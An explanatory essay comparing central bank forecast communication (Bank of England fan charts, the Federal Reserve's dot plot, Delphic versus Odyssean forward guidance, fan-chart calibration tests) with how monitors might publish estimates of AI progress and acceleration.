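# Fan charts, dot plots and forward guidance as models for publishing estimates of AI progress

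## Three ways of publishing an uncertain outlook, and why AI monitors might copy them

Central banks set interest rates to keep inflation low and stable, and since the 1990s many have also published what they expect to happen. Three formats have become well known. A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen with time, each holding a stated share of the probability. A dot plot shows the interest rate that each US Federal Reserve official thinks appropriate at given dates. Forward guidance is a public statement about the likely course of future policy. People who monitor AI want to publish regular estimates of how fast its progress is speeding up. These estimates are uncertain, and readers may take them to be firmer than they are, a problem central banks have dealt with for about thirty years.

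### Why central banks talk about the future

A central bank steers the economy mainly through a very short-term interest rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which the Federal Reserve's *What is forward guidance, and how is it used* defines as the rate banks pay for overnight borrowing. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a group of Federal Reserve officials, sets a target for it. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive and tends to slow spending and inflation, and a lower rate does the reverse. But households and firms mostly take out mortgages and business loans that run for years, and the bond market largely sets the rates on those.

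Expectations connect the two. Someone with money to invest for two years can buy a two-year bond, or buy a one-year bond and then another. If one choice clearly paid better, investors would crowd into it, so the two-year rate settles near the average of today's one-year rate and the one-year rate that investors expect next year:

$$i_{\text{two-year}} \approx \frac{i_{\text{now}} + i_{\text{expected next year}}}{2}$$

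If the one-year interest rate is 4% today and investors expect it to be 2% next year, a two-year loan costs about 3% a year. If investors come to expect 4% next year instead, the two-year rate rises to about 4%, even though the central bank has done nothing. The match is never exact, because investors usually want some extra return for risk. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, explained this mechanism in a 2013 speech and once joked that monetary policy is 98% talk and 2% action, according to Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023).

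For a long time, central bankers were deliberately vague in public. Sablik (2022) recalls in *The Future of Forward Guidance* that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, kept his statements vague to avoid upsetting markets. In Britain, the push for openness came with the adoption of an inflation target in 1992. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank with an inflation target has to set rates with future inflation in mind, and it can hardly explain its decisions without showing a forecast.

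### The fan chart

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast in February 1993, as a single line with a blue shaded area around it. Staff drew the edges of the blue area by adding and subtracting the average size of their past errors, so inflation should have landed inside it only a little more than half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley, who all worked at the Bank, write in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers focused on the central line, made too much of small changes in it, and often took the edges for upper and lower limits. They give no count of how many readers made the mistake, but the Bank took it seriously enough to drop the chart.

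The fan chart replaced it in February 1996. At each date along the horizontal axis, the deepest red band has a 10% chance of containing inflation. Each lighter pair of bands, one on either side, adds another 10%, until the fan covers 90%. The last 10% lies in the white space outside. If the fan two years ahead ran from 0% to 5%, the Bank would be giving inflation a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 5% or below zero.

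A density forecast gives a probability distribution instead of a single number. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British research body, started publishing one in the same month as the Bank of England, according to *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (2020).

A newspaper that reduces a forecast distribution to one central number can correctly report the mode, the median or the mean, and these can differ. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance that inflation will be 2%, a 35% chance that it will be 3% and a 25% chance that it will be 6%. The mode, the most likely value, is 2%. The median, the value with half the probability on each side, is 3%. The mean, the probability-weighted average, is about 3.4%.

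The Bank chose the mode for its central projection. Britton and colleagues give an example from 1997, when several building societies (lenders owned by their customers) became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year. If that was wrong, people were much more likely to spend more than the Bank assumed than to spend less. A lopsided risk like this raises the mean but not the mode, so readers who look only at the central projection miss it.

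Every such forecast also has a conditioning assumption, something it takes as given. The early fan charts assumed that the Bank would leave interest rates unchanged, and the bands left out any uncertainty about rates. The Bank later switched to the path of rates that market prices implied. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises in the speech *Central reservations*, and says they ought to miss if the assumed path does not come about. For AI, the assumption might be that governments put no new limits on training large models, and readers who overlook it will mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one.

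The fan chart has lost some of its standing lately. Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended retiring the chart, and Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected the reactions of professional Bank-watchers. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank decided to keep fan charts "for now", basing them on past forecast errors. In April 2026, during an energy shock, the Bank published three scenarios, or worked-out alternative courses of events, instead of a central forecast. By November, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection, alongside two scenarios.

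### The dot plot

The Federal Reserve shows its officials' opinions individually, in a dot plot. Each dot marks the interest rate that one unnamed official considers appropriate for the end of a given year. The first dot plot came out on 25 January 2012, five days after the Federal Reserve (2012) released a blank template so that people could learn the format. The chart appears in the Summary of Economic Projections (SEP), a quarterly publication of officials' forecasts.

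In its 2012 explanatory note, the Federal Reserve defined "appropriate" policy as the path that an official thinks most likely to produce the best results for employment and prices. A dot therefore records what one official thinks the committee should do if the economy develops as that official expects, which can differ from what the official expects the committee to do. The officials also disagreed widely. In a companion chart from January 2012, three of 17 thought the first rate rise should come in 2012, and two thought it should come in 2016. The rise came in December 2015, a year that four of them had picked.

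In the June 2026 dot plot, nine of the eighteen participating officials wanted a higher rate by the end of the year, eight wanted to hold it at 3.50% to 3.75%, and one wanted a cut (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). Investors usually look at the median dot, which fell halfway between a hold and a quarter-point rise, at a rate that no official had chosen.

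That median also differs from the median of a fan chart because it is the middle of a group of people's forecasts. All 18 people could place their dots in a neat row at 4% while each was still very unsure. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* likewise notes that each dot shows one person's baseline forecast without the considerable uncertainty around it. The missing nineteenth dot belonged to the chair, Kevin Warsh, who has a task force reviewing the dot plot. The plot's future was still undecided at the end of November, according to *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 金融界.

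### Forward guidance

Forward guidance puts the outlook into words. In August 2003 the federal funds rate stood at 1%, the Federal Reserve thought inflation was too low, and traders were betting on rate rises that the committee had no plans to make. Greenspan proposed telling them that low rates could last "for a considerable period". Eight of the 18 members present wanted to drop the sentence. Greenspan reassured one sceptic that the definition of a considerable period was "very flexible", and kept the sentence in. The *Wall Street Journal* called it a "Surprise Commitment" in a headline the next day. The committee raised rates ten months later, after changing the wording in stages, as Brookings recounts.

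The guidance grew more explicit after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2008 the committee said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time", and in August 2011 it gave a date, "at least through mid-2013". In December 2012 it replaced dates with conditions, saying it would hold off raising rates as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation stayed at or below 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained steady. The Federal Reserve dropped forward guidance from its statement in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*).

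The 2012 version disclosed part of what economists call a reaction function, the rule by which a decision-maker responds to new data. Money and Banking estimated such a rule from the median projections in 32 issues of the SEP:

$$i = r^{*} + p + a\,(p - p^{*}) - b\,(u - u^{*})$$

Here $i$ is the policy rate, $p$ is inflation and $p^{*}$ its target, $u$ is unemployment and $u^{*}$ its normal level, and $r^{*}$ is the inflation-adjusted rate that goes with a balanced economy. The estimates were about 2¼ for $1+a$ and ½ for $b$, so the projected interest rate rises by about 2¼ percentage points when projected inflation rises by one point, but falls by only about half a point when unemployment rises by one point. The rule accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the rate projections, which is a good fit for something so simple, although it treats a changing committee as one person.

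Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said in November 2026 that announcing a path for interest rates has limited value in ordinary times, 金融界 reported. She wanted outsiders to understand instead how officials would respond to changes in the economy, so that investors could adjust their expectations as data came in.

### Estimates of AI acceleration

An AI acceleration estimate is a published figure for how much AI is speeding up AI research, or for how fast AI progress itself is changing. A company might report that AI assistance lets its programmers work one and a half times as fast, a factor that researchers call uplift. An outside group might report that some measure of AI ability, which used to double every eight months, now doubles every four. The first figure can rise without much change in the second, because faster coding does little for progress if experiments still have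 to wait for computers.

Several kinds of organisation publish estimates of AI progress in 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasting groups publish estimated dates or probabilities for AI milestones. AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research AI does.

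An alarm that stays silent until AI progress becomes dangerously fast would be simpler, but it is hard to decide where to set it. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explained why the group wanted a continuous scale. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models go from failing them to getting nearly everything right, and then the test no longer measures progress. Comparing an old easy test with a new hard one is a matter of judgement, and people bring different prior beliefs to it. METR instead timed people with relevant expertise on tasks running from a few seconds to about ten hours, and placed every model on that one scale. In the results Rein described in September 2025, the time horizon had grown for five or six years along a fairly smooth exponential curve, which has no obvious point at which to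 set an alarm.

The signs also conflict. Rein noted that models could solve mathematics olympiad problems that very few people can solve, but often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. An alarm based on olympiad problems would have gone off while one based on errands would not. A continuous estimate can reflect both and change gradually. However, when it moves from 1.4 to 1.6, readers have to work out for themselves what has changed and how sure the publisher is, whereas an alarm at least makes clear when somebody is supposed to act.

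### A promise, a fact or one point in a range

People can read a published forecast as a promise, a fact or one point in a range. In the Federal Reserve's Summary of Economic Projections of December 2018, the median projection put the federal funds rate at 3.1% at the end of 2021. Someone who read that as a promise to raise the rate to 3.1% might feel misled if the committee did not, and someone who read it as a fact might put it in a budget. The Federal Reserve did publish a range in the minutes three weeks later, which Money and Banking gives as a 70% interval from 0.7% to 5.5%. The pandemic came, and at the end of 2021 the rate was close to zero, below the interval. A 70% interval should miss three times in ten, so one miss proves little about the forecasters, but a budget built on 3.1% would have been wrong by about three percentage points.

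How people read a forecast probably depends on how much the forecaster controls the outcome. The Federal Reserve sets the interest rate that its dots describe, so it is natural to read them as a promise. The Bank of England influences inflation but does not set it. METR has no control over how fast AI companies improve their models, and readers seem more likely to mistake its figures for settled fact than for a promise. An AI company that forecasts the pace of its own research is closer to the Federal Reserve's position.

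The audience also matters, and the evidence differs for each one. Professional traders bet money on their interpretation, so it shows up in prices within minutes. In 2003 the committee could see from the prices of futures, contracts whose value depends on the later federal funds rate, that traders had not understood its intentions. The press and the public leave less evidence of how they interpret projections, so researchers rely mostly on headlines, surveys and experiments. A result about bond traders, who read projections for a living, may not apply to someone who sees one number in a news alert. The Bank of England already writes for different audiences, as Dhami and colleagues describe, by publishing a short summary of each decision along with a much longer report.

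Officials who must act are a harder case, because a published number can change what they do. At the 2003 meeting, Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, feared that the new sentence would set a precedent for explicit statements about future policy. Warsh told senators in 2026 that officials are human and hold on to a forecast longer than they should once they have announced it. According to Brookings, Donald Kohn, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, and the economist Gauti Eggertsson argue that guidance issued in 2020 delayed the Fed's response to the inflation that followed. The evidence is a few episodes, which people interpret differently. With AI, the officials who must act would mostly be in governments and using somebody else's estimate, so they would have less reason to defend it and would perhaps know less about what went into it.

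## When a forecast amounts to a promise: the theory

In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee announced that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates "at least through late 2014". The committee may have been predicting that a weak economy would lead it to keep rates near zero under its usual policy, or it may have been promising to keep them there even if the economy recovered early. A forecast of a weak economy gives people a reason to spend less, while a promise of cheap borrowing after the recovery gives them a reason to spend more.

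### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, called the two readings Delphic and Odyssean. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is only a forecast of the economy and of the central bank's own actions. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a course it might later prefer to abandon, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Evans sat on the committee at the time, and a footnote in the paper mentions the temptation to ask him which kind "late 2014" was.

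Guidance is a promise rather than a forecast if it changes the committee's reaction function, meaning how it sets rates in response to the economy. Suppose the committee normally starts raising rates when unemployment falls to 6%, and expects unemployment to reach that level in late 2014. If unemployment falls to 6% in mid-2013 instead, a committee that only forecast a rate rise in late 2014 will raise rates in 2013 without breaking its word, while one that promised to hold rates until then will wait. If unemployment reaches 6% in late 2014 as expected, both committees will raise rates then, and an outsider can't tell from their behaviour which kind of guidance they gave.

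The wording in 2012 favoured the Delphic reading. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist David Romer noted that the committee had explicitly tied low rates to forecast economic conditions, so policy would change if conditions did. Another economist, Michael Woodford, cited the *New York Times* headline, "Fed Signals That a Full Recovery Is Years Away". Market forecasts of interest rates several years ahead fell after the announcement, as they would have under either reading.

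Campbell and colleagues looked for this difference in how private forecasters responded to Federal Reserve statements between 1994 and 2007. If a hint of higher rates revealed only that the committee had become tougher on inflation, forecasters should have expected more unemployment and less inflation. Instead, they expected less unemployment and more inflation. They seem to have concluded that the committee knew something good about the economy. In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attributed these responses entirely to Delphic guidance. A large part of the movement in interest-rate futures remained unexplained, so the statements may have conveyed some Odyssean guidance as well. Woodford thought that the Federal Reserve had hardly ever tried to give any, in which case the older data can't show whether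 people would have believed it.

### Why a promise has to bind

Central banks normally fight a slump by cutting the short-term interest rate, but they can't cut it far below zero, because savers would then do better holding cash. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is roughly the ordinary rate minus expected inflation. If the economy needs a real rate of −2% and people expect no inflation, an ordinary rate of zero is still two points too high. The central bank could close the gap by getting people to expect 2% inflation.

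Japan was in this position in the late 1990s. Krugman argued in *It's Baaack! Japan's Slump and the Return of the Liquidity Trap* (1998) that creating more money did not help because people expected the Bank of Japan to return to stable prices as soon as it could, and so treated the extra money as temporary. His remedy was for the bank to "credibly promise to be irresponsible", which meant convincing the public that it would let prices rise. Central banks usually have the opposite problem of convincing the public that they will keep inflation down.

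Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, calculated how much inflation a central bank should promise to allow after a slump. In their model, a shock lowers the real interest rate needed to keep output at its potential to −2%, and each quarter the shock has a 90% chance of continuing into the next. A central bank that always aims for zero inflation cuts its rate to zero and raises it again as soon as the shock ends. Because everyone expects this, output falls 14% below its potential and prices fall at 10% a year. A permanent inflation target of 2% would prevent the slump, but it would also mean inflation in every normal year.

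In the model, the best policy is for the bank to promise that it will keep its rate at zero after the shock ends. If the shock lasts fifteen quarters, the rate stays at zero for five more, and the bank accepts a boom and some inflation. People who expect the boom spend more during the slump, which prevents most of the fall in output and prices. Eggertsson and Woodford assumed that everyone believes the promise, which is the hard part in practice. The five quarters depend on the numbers they chose for the shock.

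A forecast would not have the same effect as a promise. If the central bank only predicts what it will do under its usual rule, people will still expect it to raise rates at the first opportunity, and that expectation makes the slump so deep. Woodford pointed out in his 2012 comment that announcing a later date for the first rise could even do harm, because people who take it to mean a longer slump under the same rule will cut their spending.

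### Why the bank would want to break it

Once the slump is over, people have already done the spending that the promise was meant to encourage, and keeping the promise would bring the bank only the inflation it agreed to tolerate. The bank would be better off raising rates at that point, and anyone who foresees this will not believe the promise in the first place.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but includes a step that will no longer be best when its time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses are built, it makes sense to build levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees.

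Their two-period version shows where the trouble comes from. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the government's decisions in the two periods, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the public's, and $S$ the welfare of society, which depends on all four. The public chooses $x_1$ with an eye on the $g_2$ it expects. A government that waits until the second period, and then does what is best, sets

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial g_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial g_2} = 0$$

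A government that could settle everything at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial g_2}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right)$$

This term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. In the flood-plain case, $x_1$ is the number of houses and $g_2$ is the height of the levees. By the second period $x_1$ is already fixed, so a government that takes each situation as given ignores the term. It weighs all the future consequences of its decision correctly, but it no longer has any reason to care about what people expected in the past.

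Campbell and colleagues write that a central bank, unlike Odysseus with his rope, has only its reputation to bind it to a promise. The public may also doubt guidance about the distant future because current committee members can't bind their successors, according to an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Robert Hall, another participant in the 2012 discussion, was less worried. He argued that central banks are always tempted to allow too much inflation, and have shown since the 1970s that they can commit themselves to resisting it. But his examples are commitments to keep prices stable, which central bankers want to be known for anyway. To promise higher inflation for a while, they would have to risk that reputation.

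### What readers can infer from dates, thresholds and vague phrases

Suppose a central bank has said it will keep rates low, and unemployment then falls much faster than anyone expected. How much a reader can work out about the bank's response depends on the form of the guidance. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee compared the options in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* in August 2013, when it decided to give explicit guidance.

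Open-ended guidance uses a phrase such as "for an extended period". Readers can guess that falling unemployment brings the end of the period closer, but they could have guessed that without any guidance. The bank stays free to decide when the period ends and reveals very little of its reaction function.

A date is easy to understand, and most people will remember it, but it doesn't show which surprises would move it, or how far. Almost any change in the economy ought to change the date. The committee also worried that people who had not realised this might mistake the forecast for a promise, and think the bank had broken it when the date moved.

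With a threshold, the bank links its decision to economic conditions, as the Federal Reserve did in December 2012 with unemployment of 6.5%. Readers who see unemployment nearing the threshold can then infer that a rise in rates may be near too. This only works for people who know the unemployment rate and have some idea where it is going, and the committee accepted that many households would not.

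It also distinguished a threshold from a trigger. The bank reconsiders its policy at a threshold, but at a trigger it raises rates whatever else is happening. A trigger would tell readers more, but the committee rejected it because no single indicator sums up an economy. The committee did add "knockouts", conditions such as a risk to financial stability that would cancel the guidance on unemployment.

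A threshold can be informative without being much of a promise. Harrison, Boneva and Waldron (2015), in *Hedging the zero bound with threshold-based forward guidance*, simulated an economy in which a central bank at the zero bound promises not to raise rates until inflation reaches a stated level. When that level was the bank's normal inflation target, the outcomes were almost the same as with no promise, because the bank was only describing what it would have done anyway. A threshold somewhat above the target helped the economy and made inflation less variable. A promise to hold rates for four periods regardless of conditions made inflation more variable, because it gave too much help in good times and too little in bad ones.

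Harrison and colleagues also found that the threshold promise was much less time-inconsistent than the promise tied to a date. If the economy recovers quickly, inflation crosses the threshold and the bank is free to raise rates. A bank that has named a date still has to keep rates low in a boom, when it most wants to raise them. They assumed that the public fully believed both promises, so their results don't show how many people would believe either one.

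### How far a reader should move

Suppose a reader expects the interest rate to be 3% in two years, and the central bank publishes a projection of 3.25%. The pass-through is the share of that quarter-point surprise that the reader adds to their own forecast. A reader who takes the projection as a binding promise raises their forecast to 3.25%, while one who takes it as an uncertain forecast should raise theirs only part of the way. Simple algebra gives the right share.

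Call the eventual rate $r$, the reader's forecast $m$ and the projection $y$. The reader's errors have variance $s_0^2$ and the projection's errors have variance $s_1^2$. Assume for now that neither forecast is biased and that their errors are independent. If the reader moves by a share $w$ of the surprise, the new forecast is $m + w(y - m)$, and its error is

$$(1-w)(m - r) + w(y - r)$$

The variance of this error is $(1-w)^2 s_0^2 + w^2 s_1^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $(1-w)s_0^2 = w s_1^2$, and so

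$$w = \frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2 + s_1^2}$$

A reader who considers the projection just as reliable as their own forecast should move halfway to it, to 3.125%. As $s_1^2$ approaches zero, $w$ approaches one.

In the Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), economists estimate that market expectations initially move by about 0.2 of a surprise in the dot plot. Put into the formula, that gives

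$$0.2 = \frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2 + s_1^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_1^2 = 4\,s_0^2$$

The reader moves from 3% to 3.05%, treating the projection's typical error as twice their own. If their own forecast is usually off by half a point, they are acting as if the dots are usually off by a full point.

That is a harsh verdict on the Federal Reserve's officials, and perhaps an undeserved one. At many horizons the dots have had smaller errors than consensus surveys and several market-based forecasts, according to Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*. Dropping the assumption of independent errors helps a little. Traders and officials study the same data and make some of the same mistakes. If $k$ is the covariance of their errors, the best share becomes

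$$w = \frac{s_0^2 - k}{s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2k}$$

and a share of 0.2 then implies $s_1^2 = 4s_0^2 - 3k$. With $k$ equal to half of $s_0^2$, the projection's error variance only has to be two and a half times the reader's. But if the projection is at least as accurate as the reader's forecast, the best share is at least one half, whatever the value of $k$. Either traders on the day of a release know more than the forecasters in Engstrom's comparison, or they pay the dots less attention than they should.

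Groups of very different readers can also produce the same average. If one trader in five took the dots as a promise, the other four ignored them, and all five counted equally, the average share would still be 0.2. Full pass-through doesn't necessarily mean that anyone sees a promise, because a reader who mistakes the projection for a settled fact also moves one for one. The benchmark can show that readers as a group are discounting a number, but to find out whether those who don't discount it feel promised something, a researcher has to ask them or watch what they do when the number changes.

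### Can someone promise what they do not control?

The issuer's control over the outcome might be enough to determine whether a forecast amounts to a promise, without any measurement. Eggertsson and Woodford observed that people who doubt a central bank's commitment about future interest rates can only be doubting its will to keep it. With inflation, people can also doubt the bank's ability to deliver the promised rate. In 1999 Kunio Okina of the Bank of Japan argued that an inflation target of 2% would not be very credible while short-term rates were at zero. An inflation projection is therefore at most a promise to try to reach the projected rate.

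An outside AI monitor controls neither AI progress nor the response to it, so an estimate that nobody else has used can hardly be taken for a promise. If the monitor estimates that AI is making research 1.5 times as fast and the true figure turns out to be 1.3, the monitor was wrong but has not broken a promise.

People treat an estimate differently once somebody ties a pledge to it. Suppose a government announces that AI companies will need its approval for large training runs once the monitor's figure reaches 2. The monitor has promised nothing, just as a statistics office promises nothing when it publishes the unemployment rate that a central bank uses as a threshold. But companies will now see a figure of 1.9 as a sign that the approval rule may be close, and they will plan around it. If the monitor then improves its method and the 1.9 becomes 1.6, people who wanted the rule may feel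 cheated, and some of them will blame the monitor. Because it controls its method and publication dates, they can accuse it of changing them for convenience.

The pledge itself has the flood-plain problem. If companies expect the government to back down rather than interrupt expensive projects, they have a reason to start those projects before the figure reaches 2. Each project they start gives the government more reason to back down. A reader who sees 1.9 therefore has to judge whether the government will keep its pledge as well as whether the monitor is accurate.

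An AI company's forecast of its own progress falls somewhere between a central bank's forecast of its interest rate, which it sets, and its forecast of inflation, which it only influences. A company that expects AI to do half of its research by the end of next year decides how much computing power to devote to that aim, but not whether the methods will succeed. Investors and staff could reasonably take the forecast as a target, and if the company later wants to slow down for safety, having published it gives the company a reason not to. Outsiders may also revise their own forecasts a lot simply because the company knows more about its unreleased systems. This corresponds to a small $s_1^2$ in the formula, so high pass-through would not show that they had taken the forecast as a promise. The company's interest in sounding successful has the opposite effect, since a reader who suspects bias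 should adjust the forecast downward before updating on it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The argument from control also assumes that publishing an estimate doesn't affect the outcome, but in economics it often does. A central bank's gloomy forecast can be partly self-fulfilling, because people who hear it may spend less and so weaken the economy. A forecast can also be self-defeating, if it provokes a response that stops it from coming true. An estimate that AI progress is accelerating could attract investment that speeds progress up, or persuade governments to impose limits that slow it down.

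A small model shows what this does to a forecaster. Suppose that, with no published estimate, AI progress over the next year would be $d$ percentage points faster than people expect. The monitor publishes a figure of $f$ points, and the reaction changes the outcome by $b$ points for each point published. The outcome is then $d + bf$. For the published figure to come true, $f$ has to equal $d + bf$, which gives

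$$f = \frac{d}{1-b}$$

This makes sense as long as $b$ is below one. Take $d = 10$. If the reaction is restrictive, with $b = -0.25$, a monitor that publishes 10 will see an outcome of 7.5 and look alarmist. It should have published 8, which would have matched the outcome. If the reaction is mostly extra investment, with $b = 0.2$, the forecast that comes true is 12.5.

A monitor is unlikely to know $b$, or even whether it is positive. It could instead publish the estimate of 10 and state that it assumes nobody changes course because of it. An outcome of 7.5 then wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong, but the monitor would be harder to check, because critics can't observe what would have happened if nobody had reacted. And whenever $b$ is not zero, the monitor has some influence over AI progress after all, so readers who notice this may wonder whether it chose the figure for its accuracy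 or for its effect.

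## Bank of England fan charts and how well they forecast

Because the Bank of England attaches probabilities to its inflation forecasts, anyone can check how often inflation fell within the predicted ranges. For the first several years, the fan charts were probably too wide. They were then far too narrow for the financial crisis of 2008 and the inflation of 2021 and 2022. In 2024, a review recommended that the Bank drop the charts, partly because few people looked at them.

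### How the committee's judgement becomes a fan

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which has set British interest rates since 1997, chooses a mode, a spread and a skew for each forecast. To set the mode, members agree on the assumptions they consider most likely, and Bank staff run these through an economic model to produce a central path for inflation, as Britton and colleagues describe.

Staff start with the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years to set the width of the fans. The committee can then widen or narrow the fans if the future looks more or less uncertain than the past. In February 2003 it temporarily widened them because of the threat of war in Iraq, according to the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC’s fan charts* (2005).

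To set the skew, staff rerun the model with a plausible alternative assumption for each risk that members think is lopsided, and the committee gives that alternative a probability weight. For example, an alternative that would raise inflation two years ahead by 1.6 percentage points, given a weight of 25%, contributes 0.4 points. Staff add up the contributions from all such risks and use the total as the gap between the mean and the mode. They do this for one and two years ahead and interpolate the other quarters.

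These choices define a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. Its density is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma_1^2)} & \text{if } x \le \mu \\[4pt] A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma_2^2)} & \text{if } x \ge \mu \end{cases} \qquad A = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mode, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure the spread below and above it. The constant $A$ makes the two halves meet at the same height and the total probability come to one. The probability of ending up above the mode is $\sigma_2/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$, and the mean is

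$$\text{mean} = \mu + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

If the mode is 2.0%, with $\sigma_1 = 1.0$ and $\sigma_2 = 1.5$, the chance of inflation above 2.0% is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The median is therefore higher than the mode, at about 2.32%. The mean is 2.0 + 0.798 × 0.5, or about 2.40%.

The darkest band marks the mode. To draw it, staff start at the mode and move outwards in both directions, keeping the density equal at the two edges, until they have enclosed 10% of the probability. In the example, the band runs from about 1.87% to 2.19%. The median falls in the next band, and the mean in the one after that. With an inflation target of 2%, someone who looked only at the darkest band would conclude that the Bank expected to hit its target, when it thought an overshoot more likely than not. The Bank later used a wider central band, which Bernanke (2024) describes in *Forecasting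 for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* as covering about 30% of the probability. In the example, that band would run from 1.61% to 2.58% and include the mode, median and mean.

Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to building the chart around the mode. The mode is the best single guess only for someone for whom every miss is equally bad, whatever its size, and that describes hardly anybody. Wallis proposed bands that leave equal probability on either side. In the example, the innermost 10% band would then run from about 2.16% to 2.48%. That band contains the median and the mean but excludes the mode, and this would probably have puzzled readers in a different way.

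Even specialists have misread some of the numbers behind the chart. The Bank's spreadsheets include an "uncertainty" figure, which researchers mistook for the standard deviation until the Bank clarified its notes in the summer of 2003, as Wallis admits in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*. The two are equal only when the fan is symmetric. In the example, the difference is small: the Bank's figure would be about 1.18 and the standard deviation about 1.26.

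### Testing the width

Economists test a fan chart by checking where each outcome fell in the distribution the Bank had published for it. In August 1998 the committee's most likely figure for inflation a year later was 2.86%. Inflation turned out to be 2.17%, and the Bank had given an 8% chance to a figure that low or lower, so this forecast scores 0.08. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, and half fall between 0.25 and 0.75.

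*Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (Wallis) was the first evaluation of the fan charts. Wallis found that the forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but the fans widened too quickly and the year-ahead forecasts did less well. *Evaluating the Bank of England density forecasts of inflation* (Clements, 2004) tested the whole distribution and the probabilities of inflation landing in ranges that mattered to the committee. According to the summary in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2009), both studies concluded that the Bank had put too much probability on high inflation a year ahead.

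Wallis's 2004 assessment covers 22 year-ahead forecasts published between August 1997 and November 2002. Fifteen outcomes landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where 11 would be expected. If the fans had been right and the forecasts independent, 15 or more would have landed there about 7% of the time. But the forecasts overlapped, so a surprise in one quarter affected several of them, and the count alone is weak evidence that the fans were too wide. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because their standard deviation was 0.42 percentage points, while the fans had an average standard deviation of about 0.59.

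The conclusion about high inflation did not last. By the end of 2003, Wallis found little sign that the fans were skewed in the wrong direction, but only because the first three outcomes of that year had all landed in the top quarter of the distribution.

The National Institute of Economic and Social Research had a worse version of the same problem. In October 1996 it published a forecast of inflation at the end of 1997 with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The errors in the seven forecasts it made a year ahead had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. For most of its forecasts, the Institute had calculated the spread from errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher and harder to predict.

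The Bank's own economists published a broader check in 2005. They counted how many outcomes had landed in the central bands, which should have held 30% and 50% of them:

| Forecast | Outcomes | In central 30% band | In central 50% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 11 (46%) | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 8 (36%) | 18 (82%) |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 25 | 8 (32%) | 13 (52%) |
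| GDP growth, two years ahead | 21 | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) |

They also ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far the scores depart from an even spread, and the Berkowitz test, which partly allows for overlapping forecasts. Neither test rejected the inflation fans up to five quarters ahead, but both rejected them at nine quarters, the longest horizon, where outcomes clustered too close to the centre. The GDP fans failed at short horizons because they were too narrow. Statisticians revised growth figures after publishing them, so even the recent past was less certain than the Bank had allowed, and the Bank widened those fans in response. Dowd (2008), in *The GDP fan charts*, also found problems at short horizons. At longer horizons, the results depended partly on which estimates of GDP growth Dowd used.

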